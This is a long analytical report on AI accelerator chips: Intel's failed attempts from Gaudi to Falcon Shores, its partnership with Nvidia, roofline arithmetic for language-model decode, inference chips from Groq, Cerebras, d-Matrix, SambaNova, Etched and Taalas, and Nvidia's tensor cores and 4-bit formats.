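Gaudi 3, which Intel announced in April 2024, had 128 gigabytes of memory, compared with 80 on Nvidia's H100, and nearly twice the advertised speed in 16-bit arithmetic. Intel priced a set of eight at $125,000, which it estimated was two-thirds of the cost of a comparable Nvidia set. It forecast $500 million of Gaudi sales for 2024. In October, Intel's chief executive, Pat Gelsinger, said the company would miss that target and blamed the transition from Gaudi 2 to Gaudi 3 and software that customers found hard to use.

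Buyers were looking for an alternative to Nvidia that year. In its first full year with the MI300X, AMD sold more than $5 billion of AI chips, ten times the target that Intel missed.

### Ponte Vecchio and Falcon Shores

While Habana was developing Gaudi, another group inside Intel was building a GPU. Its most important customer was Argonne National Laboratory, which had ordered a supercomputer, Aurora, for 2018 with Knights Hill processors. When Intel cancelled Knights Hill, the two sides agreed on a much faster machine for 2021, and Intel later chose a new GPU, Ponte Vecchio, for it.

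Ponte Vecchio combined 47 active pieces of silicon, from several manufacturing processes, in one package. Intel planned to make the pieces that do the arithmetic on its own 7-nanometre process. In July 2020 it said this process was about a year behind its internal target, and TSMC made those pieces instead. Aurora received the last of its more than 60,000 GPUs in June 2023. By then Intel had cancelled the chip's successor, Rialto Bridge, and in 2024 it stopped selling Ponte Vecchio to new customers.

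Falcon Shores was supposed to bring Intel's efforts together, but Intel changed the plan twice. In February 2022 Intel planned to put an x86 CPU and a GPU in one package, due in 2024. In 2023 it dropped the CPU, moved the date to 2025 and said the chip would combine Intel's GPU design with technology from Gaudi. In January 2025 Michelle Johnston Holthaus, then one of Intel's two interim chief executives, announced that Intel would use Falcon Shores only for internal testing. She said Intel had learned from Gaudi that customers needed complete racks as well as chips, and that it would concentrate on a later design, Jaguar Shores.

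### Did Intel hold back to protect its CPUs?

Intel had a motive to protect Xeon, its server CPU. Its data-centre group was keeping almost half of its revenue as operating profit, and Xeon lost work whenever a job moved to another company's accelerator. Larrabee and Xeon Phi fit this explanation, since both would have kept parallel computing on Intel's x86 chips.

A wish to protect CPU sales may also explain why Intel did so little with its inference chips. CPUs did much of the world's inference in the late 2010s. When Intel launched the Nervana chips in 2019, it forecast $3.5 billion of AI revenue for the year, most of it from Xeon CPUs. After buying Habana, Intel put most of its effort into training. It announced a new Habana inference chip, Greco, in 2022 but never sold it in volume. This evidence is circumstantial, and the explanation fails for training, where Intel had few CPU sales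 to lose and so no need to hold back Gaudi, Ponte Vecchio or Nervana's training chip. It was also willing to sell Gaudi 3 cheaply.

A deal that Intel turned down is better evidence. Reuters reported in August 2024, citing unnamed people with knowledge of the talks, that Intel could have bought 15% of OpenAI for $1 billion in 2017 or 2018. The companies also discussed Intel taking a further 15% in return for making hardware for OpenAI at cost. According to Reuters, Bob Swan, who became chief executive in 2018, doubted that generative AI would reach the market soon enough to repay the investment, and the data-centre group did not want to make products at cost.

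That reluctance was to be expected from managers whose products earned such high margins. Swan's doubts were a different kind of mistake, and a common one at the time. The stake would have been enormously valuable, but it would not by itself have given Intel a good accelerator, since Xeon Phi was being phased out and Nervana had nothing on general sale. Intel might, however, have gained a demanding customer that needed Intel's chips to work and could tell its engineers what was wrong with them.

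### Was x86 the problem?

Intel's use of x86 cores largely explains why Larrabee and Xeon Phi failed. Each core needed circuits to decode x86 instructions and to keep its copy of the data consistent with every other core's, and GPUs do without most of these circuits. The choice of x86 probably hurt Intel's strategy more than its hardware. Because the cores were x86, Intel could convince itself that the software problem was already solved, and it was slow to build the kind of neural-network library that Nvidia released in 2014.

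The first version of Falcon Shores also relied partly on x86, since it put x86 CPU cores and a GPU in the same package. Intel gave up that plan after little more than a year. Gaudi, Ponte Vecchio and Nervana's training chip did not use x86 for their main calculations. Nervana's inference chip contained two x86 cores, but they only assisted the specialised circuits. Intel's insistence on x86 therefore explains its failures up to about 2017, but not the later failures of chips that did not rely on x86.

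### How much damage did the changes of direction do?

A customer who followed Intel's advice from 2012 to 2025 would have tuned programs for Phi's vector units, switched to Nervana's software, then to Habana's, and then prepared for oneAPI, the system Intel developed for its GPUs. By contrast, programmers who learned CUDA in 2007 could carry most of their knowledge and much of their code from one Nvidia chip to the next.

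Intel cancelled Nervana's training chip about two months after launching it. Gaudi 3 suffered before it shipped, because Intel had already announced that Falcon Shores, a GPU, would replace it. A company that spent months adapting its models to Gaudi 3 would have to redo at least part of that work. Intel replied that customers who wrote in PyTorch would notice little difference. That might have reassured them if Gaudi's software had been easy to use, but Gelsinger himself conceded that it was not, and even the move from Gaudi 2 to Gaudi 3 had lost Intel sales.

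Intel made its problems worse by running two programmes at once. From 2020, Habana and the GPU group each needed its own compilers, libraries and engineers to help customers, while Nvidia had far more people working on a single platform.

The changes cannot explain the failure of Larrabee, which came first, or of Xeon Phi, which Intel supported for most of a decade. They were also partly a result of failure, since Intel would probably not have replaced Gaudi if it had been selling well. AMD's experience suggests they were a cause too. AMD's software was poor in 2024, but AMD had kept to one line of data-centre GPUs and one software platform since 2020, so a buyer could expect the work of adapting to an MI300X to be useful again on the next chip.

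### Were Intel's factories to blame?

Factory problems led Intel to cancel Knights Hill and delayed Ponte Vecchio, and together these setbacks made Aurora five years late. They also helped AMD, whose CPUs were made by TSMC, take server sales from Intel, and by 2024 Intel was losing money and cutting staff. A richer company might have kept Falcon Shores going for longer.

Manufacturing does not explain why the other programmes failed. Intel's factories were the best in the world when Larrabee failed. TSMC made Nervana's training chip and every generation of Gaudi, as well as Nvidia's data-centre GPUs.

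Intel's attempts failed for different reasons. The choice of x86 explains most of what went wrong before 2017, and changes of direction explain most of the problems after that. Factory problems also delayed two of the chips by years. The explanation closest to Christensen's theory is that Intel was protecting its CPU business, but this accounts only for a missed investment and perhaps the neglect of some inference chips. It does not explain why Intel spent about $2.4 billion on two startups and then gave up on the first within four years.

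### A cheaper inference chip

Intel still sells Gaudi 3, but *Intel resets its AI accelerator roadmap* (Peddie, 2026) describes its latest attempt, a move away from Gaudi to programmable GPUs based on Xe, Intel's own graphics architecture. The first of these for AI data centres is the GPU D-series, previously known as Crescent Island. According to Tom's Hardware's *Intel's Crescent Island AI accelerator officially powers new GPU D-Series products*, it lacks most or all of the circuits that GPUs use for graphics, so it is close to a specialised accelerator, though Intel calls it a GPU.

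The D-series uses LPDDR5X, the low-power memory found in phones and laptops, instead of costly HBM. Intel says it offers up to 480 gigabytes of memory, a memory speed of 1.5 terabytes a second and 1.3 quadrillion 8-bit operations a second, within 350 watts. Other manufacturers will make the 480-gigabyte cards. *Crescent Island* (Mohan and Jiang, 2026) reports that Intel's own card has 160 gigabytes.

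These speeds are modest next to Nvidia's four-year-old H100, which has faster arithmetic and more memory bandwidth, though it uses twice the power and has much less memory capacity. Llama 3 70B takes up 70 gigabytes at one byte per weight. The D-series can read that much about 21 times a second, so a single user would get at most about 21 tokens a second in decode. Batching would raise total throughput across many users, and models that use only some of their weights for each token would run faster.

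The card suits a company that wants to run a large model in an ordinary air-cooled server and does not mind slow answers. Intel was supplying samples to some customers in October, according to *인텔, AI 추론용 GPU 'D시리즈' 공개…에이전틱 AI 시장 공략* (권, 2026). For faster inference, Intel relies partly on a chip made by the startup SambaNova. Mohan and Jiang's slides include this chip, the SN50, in Intel's own range of accelerators.

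### Nvidia as shareholder and customer

In September 2025 Nvidia agreed to buy $5 billion of Intel's shares at $23.28 each, or about 215 million shares, and it completed the purchase that December. Intel's *Form 10-K* for 2025 lists 4,995 million shares in January 2026, so Nvidia held about 4.3% of the company.

The two companies also agreed to develop products together. Intel will build x86 PC processors that include Nvidia graphics, and x86 data-centre CPUs that connect to Nvidia's GPUs through NVLink, Nvidia's link between chips. Ian Buck, an Nvidia vice-president, said in Tom's Hardware's *GTC 2026* (2026) that NVLink carries 10 to 20 times as much data as PCIe, the industry standard that normally connects CPUs to GPUs. Nvidia supplies a circuit design and a small extra piece of silicon, which Intel has to build into its processor. In March 2026, Buck described the work as "progressing"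 and said that integration at this level takes time.

The agreement gives Intel a supporting role in Nvidia's systems. Nvidia also makes its own CPU, Vera, so it does not depend on Intel. Nvidia has not committed to using Intel's factories, and Jensen Huang told reporters in March that TSMC would make Nvidia's parts of the joint products.

Intel's chief executive since 2025, Lip-Bu Tan, seems comfortable with that role. In Intel's *CEO/CFO Earnings Call Comments* (2026) for the first quarter, he called the CPU "the indispensable foundation of the AI era", while in accelerators Intel would "participate, innovate and partner". His optimism has some basis, because AI agents have raised demand for server CPUs from both Intel and AMD. Revenue at Intel's Data Center and AI group rose 78% to $7.3 billion in the third quarter of 2026. *Intel's Q3'26 financial results* (Blackwood, 2026) attributes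 the rise to demand for Xeon. The group's operating margin was 42%, according to AlphaSense's *Intel Corp Earnings* (2026). Manufacturing problems and a shortage of packaging materials kept Intel from selling more, according to *Intel's CEO Is 'Disappointed' It Couldn't Meet 'Strong' CPU Demand* (Martin, 2026).

Intel does not report AI accelerator revenue separately in its results. The group's $7.3 billion in revenue includes Xeons, networking products and custom chips designed for other companies, as well as Gaudi, and the D-series was still at the sample stage. Even if accelerators made up a tenth of that revenue, which would be surprising, Intel's accelerator sales would be less than 1% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue.

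## How can a specialised chip beat a GPU at running language models?

SambaNova, whose chip Intel now offers for fast inference, is one of half a dozen startups that have tried to run language models faster than a GPU can. Most of them target the GPU's weakness during decode, when it spends nearly all its time reading from memory and most of its arithmetic units sit idle.

### The roofline model

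The roofline formula comes from Williams, Waterman and Patterson's *Roofline* (2008), which applied it to CPUs with several cores:

attainable speed = the smaller of P and B × I

Here P is the peak arithmetic rate, B is the memory bandwidth, and I is the arithmetic intensity, the number of operations per byte fetched. On a graph with I along the bottom, B × I is a rising line and P is a flat one, so the limit is shaped like a roof. The lines meet at the "ridge point", where I equals P ÷ B. Programs below that intensity are memory-bound, and those above it are compute-bound.

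The paper compares two AMD server processors. The newer one has just over four times the peak arithmetic rate but the same memory bandwidth, so its ridge point is 4.4 operations per byte instead of 1. A program with an intensity below 1 runs no faster on the newer processor.

The arithmetic speed of GPUs has since grown much faster than their memory bandwidth. Ma and Patterson calculate that the 64-bit arithmetic speed of Nvidia's GPUs rose 80-fold between 2012 and 2022, while their memory bandwidth rose 17-fold. Nvidia's B200 can perform about 4,500 trillion 8-bit operations a second and read 8 terabytes a second, so its ridge point is about 560 operations per byte.

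Prefill has an intensity well above that. With a prompt of 4,000 tokens, the chip uses each weight 4,000 times after fetching it once. In decode for a single user, it does only one multiplication and one addition for each weight it fetches. If a weight takes up one byte, the intensity is 2 operations per byte, and the B200 can perform at most 16 trillion operations a second, which is less than 0.4% of its peak.

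### Decoding a 70-billion-parameter model

Llama 3 70B has 70 billion weights. At one byte per weight, a chip must read 70 gigabytes to produce each token. Reading them at 8 terabytes a second takes 8.75 milliseconds, so a single user gets at most about 114 tokens a second.

Batching lets users share each read of the weights, but it doesn't speed up anyone's answer. With 32 users, the chip still needs 8.75 milliseconds to read the weights, and it must also read 32 KV caches, so every answer arrives a little later. The table uses the cache formula for Llama 3 70B, with two bytes per stored number, and the B200's bandwidth.

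| Users | Tokens of context each | Data read per step | Time per step | Tokens per second, each user | Tokens per second, total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,000 | 71 GB | 8.9 ms | 112 | 112 |
| 32 | 4,000 | 113 GB | 14.1 ms | 71 | 2,270 |
| 80 | 4,000 | 177 GB | 22.2 ms | 45 | 3,600 |
| 1 | 128,000 | 113 GB | 14.1 ms | 71 | 71 |
| 2 | 128,000 | 156 GB | 19.5 ms | 51 | 103 |

The B200 has about 180 gigabytes of memory, enough for roughly 80 users with short contexts or two with long ones. Even with 80 users, the arithmetic would take only about a tenth as long as reading from memory.

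These speeds are upper limits. Chen (2026), in *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited*, timed single-user decode on four Nvidia GPUs. Running Qwen 2.5 7B with a short context, the L4, a slow and cheap card, reached 81% of the speed its memory bandwidth allows, while the H100 reached 27%. Part of the difference comes from the CPU, which has to launch each of the many small programs that make up one decode step. The H100 finishes each program so quickly that the launches take up much of the time. Chen then recorded the sequence of launches once and replayed it, which made the H100 26% faster and the L4 only 3% faster. Commercial inference software already does this, so a well-run service would get closer to its limit than 27%. Even with replay, though, the H100 reached only about a third of its limit.

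Splitting a model over more GPUs combines their bandwidth, but the chips have to exchange partial results several times in every layer, which limits the speedup. *Efficient LLM Inference* (Davies, Crago and colleagues, 2025), a study from Nvidia Research, models this using a chip that resembles half a B200. With Llama 3 70B and a short context, a lone user would get 486 tokens a second from 8 chips and about 2,100 from 128, so sixteen times the hardware is only about four times as fast. With 128 chips, reading the weights takes about 0.14 milliseconds per token. The exchanges, three in each of the model's 80 layers, add 0.36 milliseconds if each takes an assumed 1.5 microseconds. At 10 microseconds per exchange, the slowest case in the study, the user would get only about 400 tokens a second.

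A specialised chip can therefore gain time in three places: reading the weights, exchanging results between chips and launching each operation.

### Keeping the model in SRAM

A processor can read SRAM, the memory inside it, much faster than memory outside it. Groq's current chip, the Groq 3 LPU, has 500 megabytes of SRAM and reads it at 150 terabytes a second, according to Nvidia, which now sells the chip. That is almost 19 times the memory bandwidth of a B200.

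But each of these chips has so little memory that holding 70 gigabytes of weights takes 140 of them, not counting the KV cache. If each chip holds one slice of the model and passes its result to the next, reading all the weights takes 0.47 milliseconds per token. That limits each user to about 2,100 tokens a second, and the time spent passing results between chips lowers the speed further.

Generating text faster than anyone can read it is useful because a reasoning model may write 20,000 tokens of working before it answers. This takes about three minutes at 114 tokens a second and less than ten seconds at 2,100. AI agents also benefit because they call a model many times in a row.

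The LPUs would produce fewer tokens in total than the same number of GPUs. Nvidia's rack of 256 LPUs has 128 gigabytes of SRAM, which leaves 58 gigabytes after loading the weights. That is enough for the caches of 43 users with short contexts, or one user with a long one. At 2,100 tokens a second each, 43 users would receive about 90,000 tokens a second in total. If 256 B200s each served 80 users at 45 tokens a second per user, they could produce about 920,000. An LPU should cost less to make than a B200 because it has no HBM, so the difference in cost per token should be smaller than the difference in output.

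Davies and colleagues reach a similar result. In their model, SRAM-only chips are nearly ten times less cost-effective than chips with HBM when users accept slow answers, but the best SRAM-only chips win when a user of a small model with a short context wants the highest possible speed. Their employer sells GPUs, so some caution is warranted, but the arithmetic is easy to check. Nvidia now sells both kinds of chip and acknowledges a similar tradeoff. Its engineers' charts at the Hot Chips conference in August showed total efficiency falling as LPUs took on more of the work, according to ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA's Groq 3 LPU Accelerators for Heterogeneous AI Compute* (2026).

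SRAM normally takes six transistors per bit, compared with one transistor and a capacitor in ordinary memory. It is also not getting cheaper the way chip designers used to expect. Huxiu's *Cerebras上市市值600亿美元，晶圆级芯片对赌蒸馏速度* (2026) reports that SRAM density did not improve between TSMC's 5-nanometre and 3-nanometre processes.

Specialised chips also have an advantage in energy use, which speed comparisons leave out. Patel and Singh cite estimates, for an older manufacturing process, that fetching 64 bits from off-chip memory takes 1,300 to 2,600 picojoules, while an arithmetic operation takes only a few.

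### Groq's scheduled chip and Cerebras's wafer

Groq and Cerebras both rely on SRAM, but they handle communication between its parts differently.

| Chip | Fast memory | Speed of that memory | Number needed for 70 GB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia B200 | about 180 GB of HBM | 8 TB/s | 1 |
| Groq 3 LPU | 0.5 GB of SRAM | 150 TB/s | 140 |
| Cerebras WSE-3 Turbo | 44 GB of SRAM | 43,200 TB/s | 2 |
| d-Matrix Corsair card | 2 GB of SRAM | 150 TB/s | 35 |

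A GPU schedules threads as it runs and keeps recently used data in caches, so nobody can predict exactly how long an operation will take. Groq removed the circuits that control this scheduling and caching. Its compiler, the software that translates a model into machine instructions, fixes in advance when each calculation happens and where each piece of data will be. It also schedules the links between chips, so a chip can use its neighbour's result at a set time without waiting for a signal. This cuts the time lost to exchanges and launches as well as to reading. StorageReview's *NVIDIA Groq 3 LPX Enters Full Production* reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis measured 3,401 tokens a second on Gemma 4 31B, a model with 31 billion weights, with a context of 100,000 tokens.

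Fixed schedules suit a model whose steps never vary. Many current models are "mixtures of experts", which send each token through only a few of many blocks of weights and select those blocks as they run, so the compiler has to plan for every possible selection. Communication with anything outside the LPUs is also irregular, so Nvidia has to put a separate programmable chip between them and its GPUs. Nvidia's LPX rack of LPUs works alongside a separate rack of GPUs. The GPUs do the prefill and the part of decode that reads the KV cache, and the LPUs do most of the rest.

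Cerebras avoids most links between chips by not cutting the chips apart. Manufacturers print many copies of a chip on a disc of silicon, called a wafer, then saw them apart. Cerebras uses almost the whole wafer as one processor, which according to Huxiu has 56 times the area of Nvidia's largest GPU. Every wafer has some defects, so Cerebras builds in spare cores and routes data around the broken ones. Its WSE-3 processor has 900,000 cores with SRAM beside them. The 2026 version, the WSE-3 Turbo, reads this memory at 43.2 petabytes a second, more than 5,000 times as fast as a B200 reads its HBM.

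The wafer's connection to the outside is much slower, at 150 gigabytes a second on the WSE-3 and 300 on the Turbo, according to ServeTheHome. This does less harm in decode than one might expect, though Huxiu treats it as a basic flaw. If each wafer holds some of the layers, only 8,192 numbers, or about 16 kilobytes, have to cross from one wafer to the next for each token of Llama 3 70B. That takes a tenth of a microsecond at the WSE-3's speed. The delay before the data arrives matters more, and The Next Web's *Cerebras launches the CS-4, its first multi-wafer system* reports that Cerebras has cut it from five microseconds to two.

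Because the connection is slow, the weights must stay on the wafer. Fetching 70 gigabytes from outside would take almost a quarter of a second per token, even on the Turbo. Two wafers can hold Llama 3 70B at one byte per weight, with 18 gigabytes left for caches. That is enough for 13 users with short contexts, but not for one user with a 128,000-token context.

Cerebras can run much larger models by adding wafers. *How Cerebras runs a 3T-parameter model on 44 GB chips* (Owen, 2026) describes how the company spreads Kimi K3, a Chinese model with about three trillion weights, over many wafers. At half a byte per weight, the model would fill at least 35. Cerebras acknowledges that on-chip memory limits how many requests it can handle at once. It has also announced a joint system with AMD in which AMD's GPUs process the prompts and Cerebras's wafers generate the tokens.

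### d-Matrix and SambaNova

Even inside a chip, moving a weight from SRAM to a multiplier takes time and energy. d-Matrix, a Californian startup, reduces both by building multipliers and adders into the SRAM itself, an approach called "in-memory computing". The weights stay in place, and the chip sends the changing inputs to them. Some other designs do the sums with electrical currents, which saves more energy but introduces errors. d-Matrix avoids these errors by using ordinary digital circuits.

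d-Matrix's Corsair is a card that fits into a standard server. Converge Digest's *d-Matrix Ramps Corsair AI Inference Platform into Full Production* (2026) reports that volume production began in June 2026. Each card has 2 gigabytes of SRAM and up to 256 gigabytes of slower, low-power memory. A small model fits in the SRAM of a few cards, but a large one needs dozens of cards or has to keep some weights in the slower memory, which makes it lose most of its speed.

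Ma and Patterson doubt that in-memory computing suits data-centre language models, because programmers would have to cut a model into pieces of 32 to 64 megabytes that rarely need to communicate. Their objection concerns processors built into DRAM, the cheap memory used in ordinary computers. It applies only partly to d-Matrix's Corsair, which uses SRAM, though Corsair's software also has to divide a model into many small pieces.

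SambaNova's chip keeps a model's weights in HBM, as a GPU does, but saves time by running groups of operations together. A GPU normally runs a model as a series of small programs, and each may write its result to memory for the next one to read. SambaNova's "dataflow" chip has a grid of arithmetic and memory units whose connections software can rearrange. The compiler lays out a whole group of operations across the grid, and data flows from one to the next without leaving the chip. This removes many of the program launches that slowed Chen's H100.

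The SN40L, which SambaNova introduced in 2023, has 520 megabytes of SRAM and 64 gigabytes of HBM, and can use up to 1.5 terabytes of ordinary memory. An operator can therefore store many models on one machine and switch between them quickly. But dataflow does not reduce the 70 gigabytes of weights that the chip must read for each token, so HBM bandwidth still limits how fast it generates them. Davies and colleagues therefore put the chip in the same class as Nvidia's Blackwell and Google's TPU. Its design is less risky than Groq's chip or Cerebras's wafer, but offers a smaller advantage when decoding for a single user.

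### Etched and Taalas

Groq and Cerebras designed their first chips before language models were important. Etched, founded in 2022, bet on the transformer, a design that Google researchers published in 2017 and that nearly all large language models use. In 2024 Etched announced Sohu, a chip that could run only transformers. It could not run the systems that choose adverts on Instagram, or AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins. This restriction let Etched leave out the circuits that make a GPU flexible and fill the space with multipliers.

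Etched advertised more than 500,000 tokens a second with Llama 70B. This was a total for many users, and under the roofline formula it had to be. Extra multipliers raise peak compute (P), which is the limit on speed in prefill and with very large batches, but they don't speed up decode for a single user, where the limit is memory bandwidth times arithmetic intensity (B × I).

The product that Etched now sells is very different. StorageNewsletter's *Etched Raises $300M at a $10.3 Billion Valuation* (2026) carries the company's description of its hardware as "architecture-agnostic". It already runs Mamba, a language model that is not a transformer. Its advantages, by Etched's own account in *Frontier Inference Clusters* (2026), have little to do with transformers as such:

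- The arithmetic circuits run at less than half the usual voltage. The energy for each operation falls roughly with the square of the voltage, so the chip can hold more multipliers without overheating. Etched says it sustains more than 80% of peak speed on very large models, whereas other chips often manage less than half.
- The chips combine HBM with SRAM and share their memory over a fast connection, which Etched says gives low delays without the small capacity of SRAM-only chips.

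Etched has not published specifications detailed enough for outsiders to check these statements. Its comparison with other chips also depends on the task, since SemiAnalysis measured an H100 at 73% of its advertised peak in plain matrix multiplication. The trading firm Jane Street received the first system in August 2026, so evidence from a customer may follow.

Taalas, the Canadian startup that AMD agreed to buy in August 2026, has gone furthest in specialising. Its HC1 chip runs one model, Llama 3.1 8B, with the weights built into the circuits. The chip does not have to load weights from memory, so the memory limit in the roofline formula no longer applies to them. A small SRAM still holds the KV cache.

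A B200 could produce at most 1,000 tokens a second for a lone user of this model at one byte per weight. Taalas says the HC1 produces about 17,000. A reviewer at CNX Software tried the public demonstration and got 15,000 to 16,000 on ordinary questions, including an outline for a 14-chapter book in 0.064 seconds. The reviewer also found that the answers were not always correct, as expected from such a small model. Willison (2026) points out in *Taalas serves Llama 3.1 8B at 17,000 tokens/second* that Taalas had also compressed the model heavily, to a mixture of 3-bit and 6-bit weights.

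The HC1 cannot switch to a better model, and its model, Llama 3.1 8B, was already 19 months old when Taalas presented the chip in February 2026. A model with a trillion weights would need about 125 chips at the same density, and a new version would make all of them obsolete. Taalas responds by making new chips quickly, changing only a few layers of wiring for each model. Futurum's *AMD Acquires Taalas to Advance AI Workload Optimization* (2026) puts the time from finished model to chip at two months.

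### Models change faster than chips

Etched made its first delivery four years after it was founded. A new GPU also takes years to design, but its maker does not have to predict as precisely what the chip will run.

Groq and Cerebras, which built their chips around SRAM, guessed wrong about how much memory models would need. They started about a decade ago, when a useful neural network could fit in the memory of a chip or a wafer. Ma and Patterson conclude that language models "soon overwhelmed on-chip SRAM capacity", and that both companies later had to add external memory.

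Mixture-of-experts models made matters worse for chips that rely on SRAM. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from late 2024, has 671 billion weights but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token. When serving one user, a GPU system reads only a small part of the model for each token and keeps the rest in comparatively cheap HBM. A system that relies on SRAM has to hold the whole model in the most expensive kind of memory, which takes more than 1,300 Groq chips at one byte per weight. This disadvantage shrinks with many users, because their tokens go to different experts and the system reads most of the model anyway.

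Specialised chips could also hold back better models. In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) uses the title phrase for cases where a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, rather than because it is the best idea. She warns that specialised chips make it more expensive to try unusual ideas. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025), a paper on designing hardware and software together, gives text diffusion as an example. A diffusion model drafts many tokens at once and then improves them over several passes, and it could lose to the transformer only because nobody has built efficient hardware for it.

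Hooker's concern is research, but her argument also has commercial implications. If most of the world's accelerators could run only transformers, new model designs would struggle, which would protect the makers of those chips. At present Nvidia benefits most from the hardware lottery. Patel and Singh cite an estimate that GPUs still bring in about 80% of accelerator revenue, so researchers develop most new models on GPUs, and a model that ran badly on them would rarely get far enough to threaten them. A startup has to wait to see which designs survive and then make them run on its own chip.

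### Do the gains from specialising run out?

A specialised chip gets much of its advantage from changes that a designer can make only once, such as removing unneeded circuits. Fuchs and Wentzlaff argue in *The Accelerator Wall* (2019) that further gains depend mostly on more transistors and will shrink as manufacturing progress slows. Bitcoin mining is an extreme case because miners repeat one fixed calculation. According to a blog post from SIGARCH, the Association for Computing Machinery's computer architecture group, mining chips changed little after a few early improvements.

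Cerebras's recent history fits the argument. The SRAM on its chips grew only from 40 to 44 gigabytes between the second and third generations. The WSE-3 Turbo has the same number of transistors and cores and the same amount of memory as the WSE-3. Xie, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Cerebras's Next Generation CS-4*, attribute the Turbo's doubled speed to more power and a higher clock frequency. Customers get twice the speed at about the same cost, but Cerebras cannot keep doubling the power.

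However, it does not follow that GPUs will catch up. GPUs depend on the same manufacturing progress, and an SRAM chip's bandwidth advantage will not disappear just because it stops growing. There may also be more one-time gains to find. Taalas found one in 2026 by removing weights from memory altogether, using a manufacturing process several years old.

### Have model designs settled?

The transformer has dominated language models for nine years, so Etched's original bet has been right so far in the narrow sense that a chip for transformers would still have work to do. But the models have kept changing in ways that matter a great deal to chip designers. The effects in the table come mainly from Ma and Patterson and from Patel and Singh, and the last column follows from the roofline formula and the cost of each kind of memory.

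| Change in the models | Effect on decode | Which chips it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Mixture of experts | Far more weights to store, fewer to read per token | Chips with HBM |
| Longer contexts | Larger caches to store and read | Chips with HBM |
| Latent attention | Cache about ten times smaller than in the original transformer | SRAM chips |
| Fewer bits per weight | Fewer bytes to store and read | SRAM chips, if their circuits support the new format |
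| State-space models, such as Mamba | A summary of fixed size in place of a growing cache | SRAM chips |
| Text diffusion | Many tokens at once, so more operations per byte | Chips with the most arithmetic, such as GPUs |

Of the changes listed, text diffusion is the biggest threat to startups that sell fast decode. Ma and Patterson note that diffusion raises only the demand for arithmetic. If it replaced token-by-token generation, memory would no longer limit GPUs' speed, and fast SRAM would lose most of its value. That replacement has not happened, and all the other changes leave decode limited by memory.

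It therefore seems reasonable to design a chip assuming that decode will need very fast memory for several more years. Designing for one kind of model is riskier, and Etched's decision to support other kinds suggests that its customers would not accept that risk. Davies and colleagues also conclude that hardware must be flexible, because the models they studied needed different balances of bandwidth, capacity and communication. This conclusion is convenient for Nvidia, which produced the study, but Etched has reached much the same one after betting on a single kind of model.

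Taalas is the least exposed to changes in model design, because it can make a new chip to follow any of them. But it needs customers who will keep using one model long enough to recover the cost of the chips. A company that sorts documents or transcribes calls might keep the same model for a year or two, but one that sells access to the best available model would have to replace its chips every few months.

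## How did Nvidia specialise its own GPUs, and why did it shelve its prefill chip?

Unlike the startups, Nvidia began with a general chip and added circuits for neural networks. In September 2025 it announced Rubin CPX, a GPU meant only for prefill, but six months later the chip was no longer in its plans.

### Tensor cores

An ordinary GPU core does one multiplication and one addition per tick of the chip's clock. A tensor core, which Nvidia introduced with the V100 in 2017, multiplies two small tables of numbers at once. The V100's version computes

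D = A × B + C

where each letter stands for a table with four rows and four columns. Each of the 16 numbers in D is the sum of four products and one number from C, so the core does 64 multiplications and 64 additions per tick. A and B hold 16-bit numbers, but the core can add up the products in 32 bits to limit rounding errors. The V100 had 640 tensor cores running at about 1.5 gigahertz, which accounts for its peak of 125 trillion operations a second. Its 5,120 ordinary cores managed about 16 trillion in 32-bit arithmetic.

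Bill Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, explained the gain at the Hot Chips conference in 2023. A GPU spends about 30 picojoules on fetching and decoding an instruction and loading its numbers. If the instruction is a single 16-bit multiply-add, the arithmetic takes only 1.5 picojoules, so nearly all the energy is overhead. A tensor-core instruction spends about 110 picojoules on arithmetic, so the same overhead adds only about a quarter. Tensor cores therefore removed most of the energy advantage that specialised chips had in multiplying tables of numbers.

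Nvidia announced the V100 in May 2017, a week before Google announced its second TPU, which could train neural networks and had a peak of 45 trillion operations a second per chip. Intel had promised its first Nervana chip but not yet released it.

Most customers did not have to rewrite their programs, because Nvidia changed the routines in cuDNN and its other libraries, which PyTorch and TensorFlow already used. Training in 16 bits did need some care, because some of the corrections that training makes to a model are smaller than about 0.00000006, the smallest positive number that the 16-bit format can represent. Micikevicius, Narang and colleagues (2017), in *Mixed Precision Training*, solved this by scaling up the corrections during the calculation and keeping a 32-bit copy of the weights. Nvidia later reduced this to a few lines of code. From 2020 its tensor cores also accepted 32-bit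 data and rounded it internally, so even unchanged programs could use them. A customer of Nervana or Habana had to adopt another company's compiler to get a similar benefit.

### From 16 bits to four

With the H100 in 2022, Nvidia introduced the Transformer Engine, which combines tensor cores for 8-bit numbers with software that tracks the range of values in each layer and uses 8 bits where they are precise enough. Multipliers for shorter numbers are much smaller, so more of them fit on a chip. The chip also has fewer bytes to read, which speeds up decode.

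The Blackwell generation, announced in 2024, went down to 4 bits with a format called NVFP4. Four bits can represent only 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4, 6 and their negatives. Nvidia therefore divides the weights into blocks of 16 and stores a scale for each block. If the largest weight in a block is 0.24, the scale is 0.04 and the chip stores that weight as 6. A weight of 0.09 becomes 2.25, which rounds to 2, so the chip later reads it as 0.08. The scale takes 8 bits, or half a bit per weight, and Llama 3 70B shrinks from 140 gigabytes to about 39.

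Such rounding can make a model worse. In the March 2026 press session that Tom's Hardware transcribed, Ian Buck said that Nvidia's engineers mix 16-bit, 8-bit and 4-bit arithmetic within a model and test each combination for speed and accuracy. Between October and January they made DeepSeek and similar models run four times as fast on GPUs that customers already owned. The work took 1.2 million GPU-hours, or about 400 GPUs running nonstop for four months.

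The table gives each chip's peak in its smallest floating-point format. The figure for Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, comes from *Another Giant Leap* (Patel, Nishball and Chen, 2025), an analysis by SemiAnalysis.

| GPU | Year | Smallest format | Trillion operations a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| P100 (no tensor cores) | 2016 | 16 bits | 21 |
| V100 | 2017 | 16 bits | 125 |
| A100 | 2020 | 16 bits | 312 |
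| H100 | 2022 | 8 bits | 1,979 |
| B200 | 2024 | 4 bits | 9,000 |
| Rubin | 2026 | 4 bits | 33,300 |

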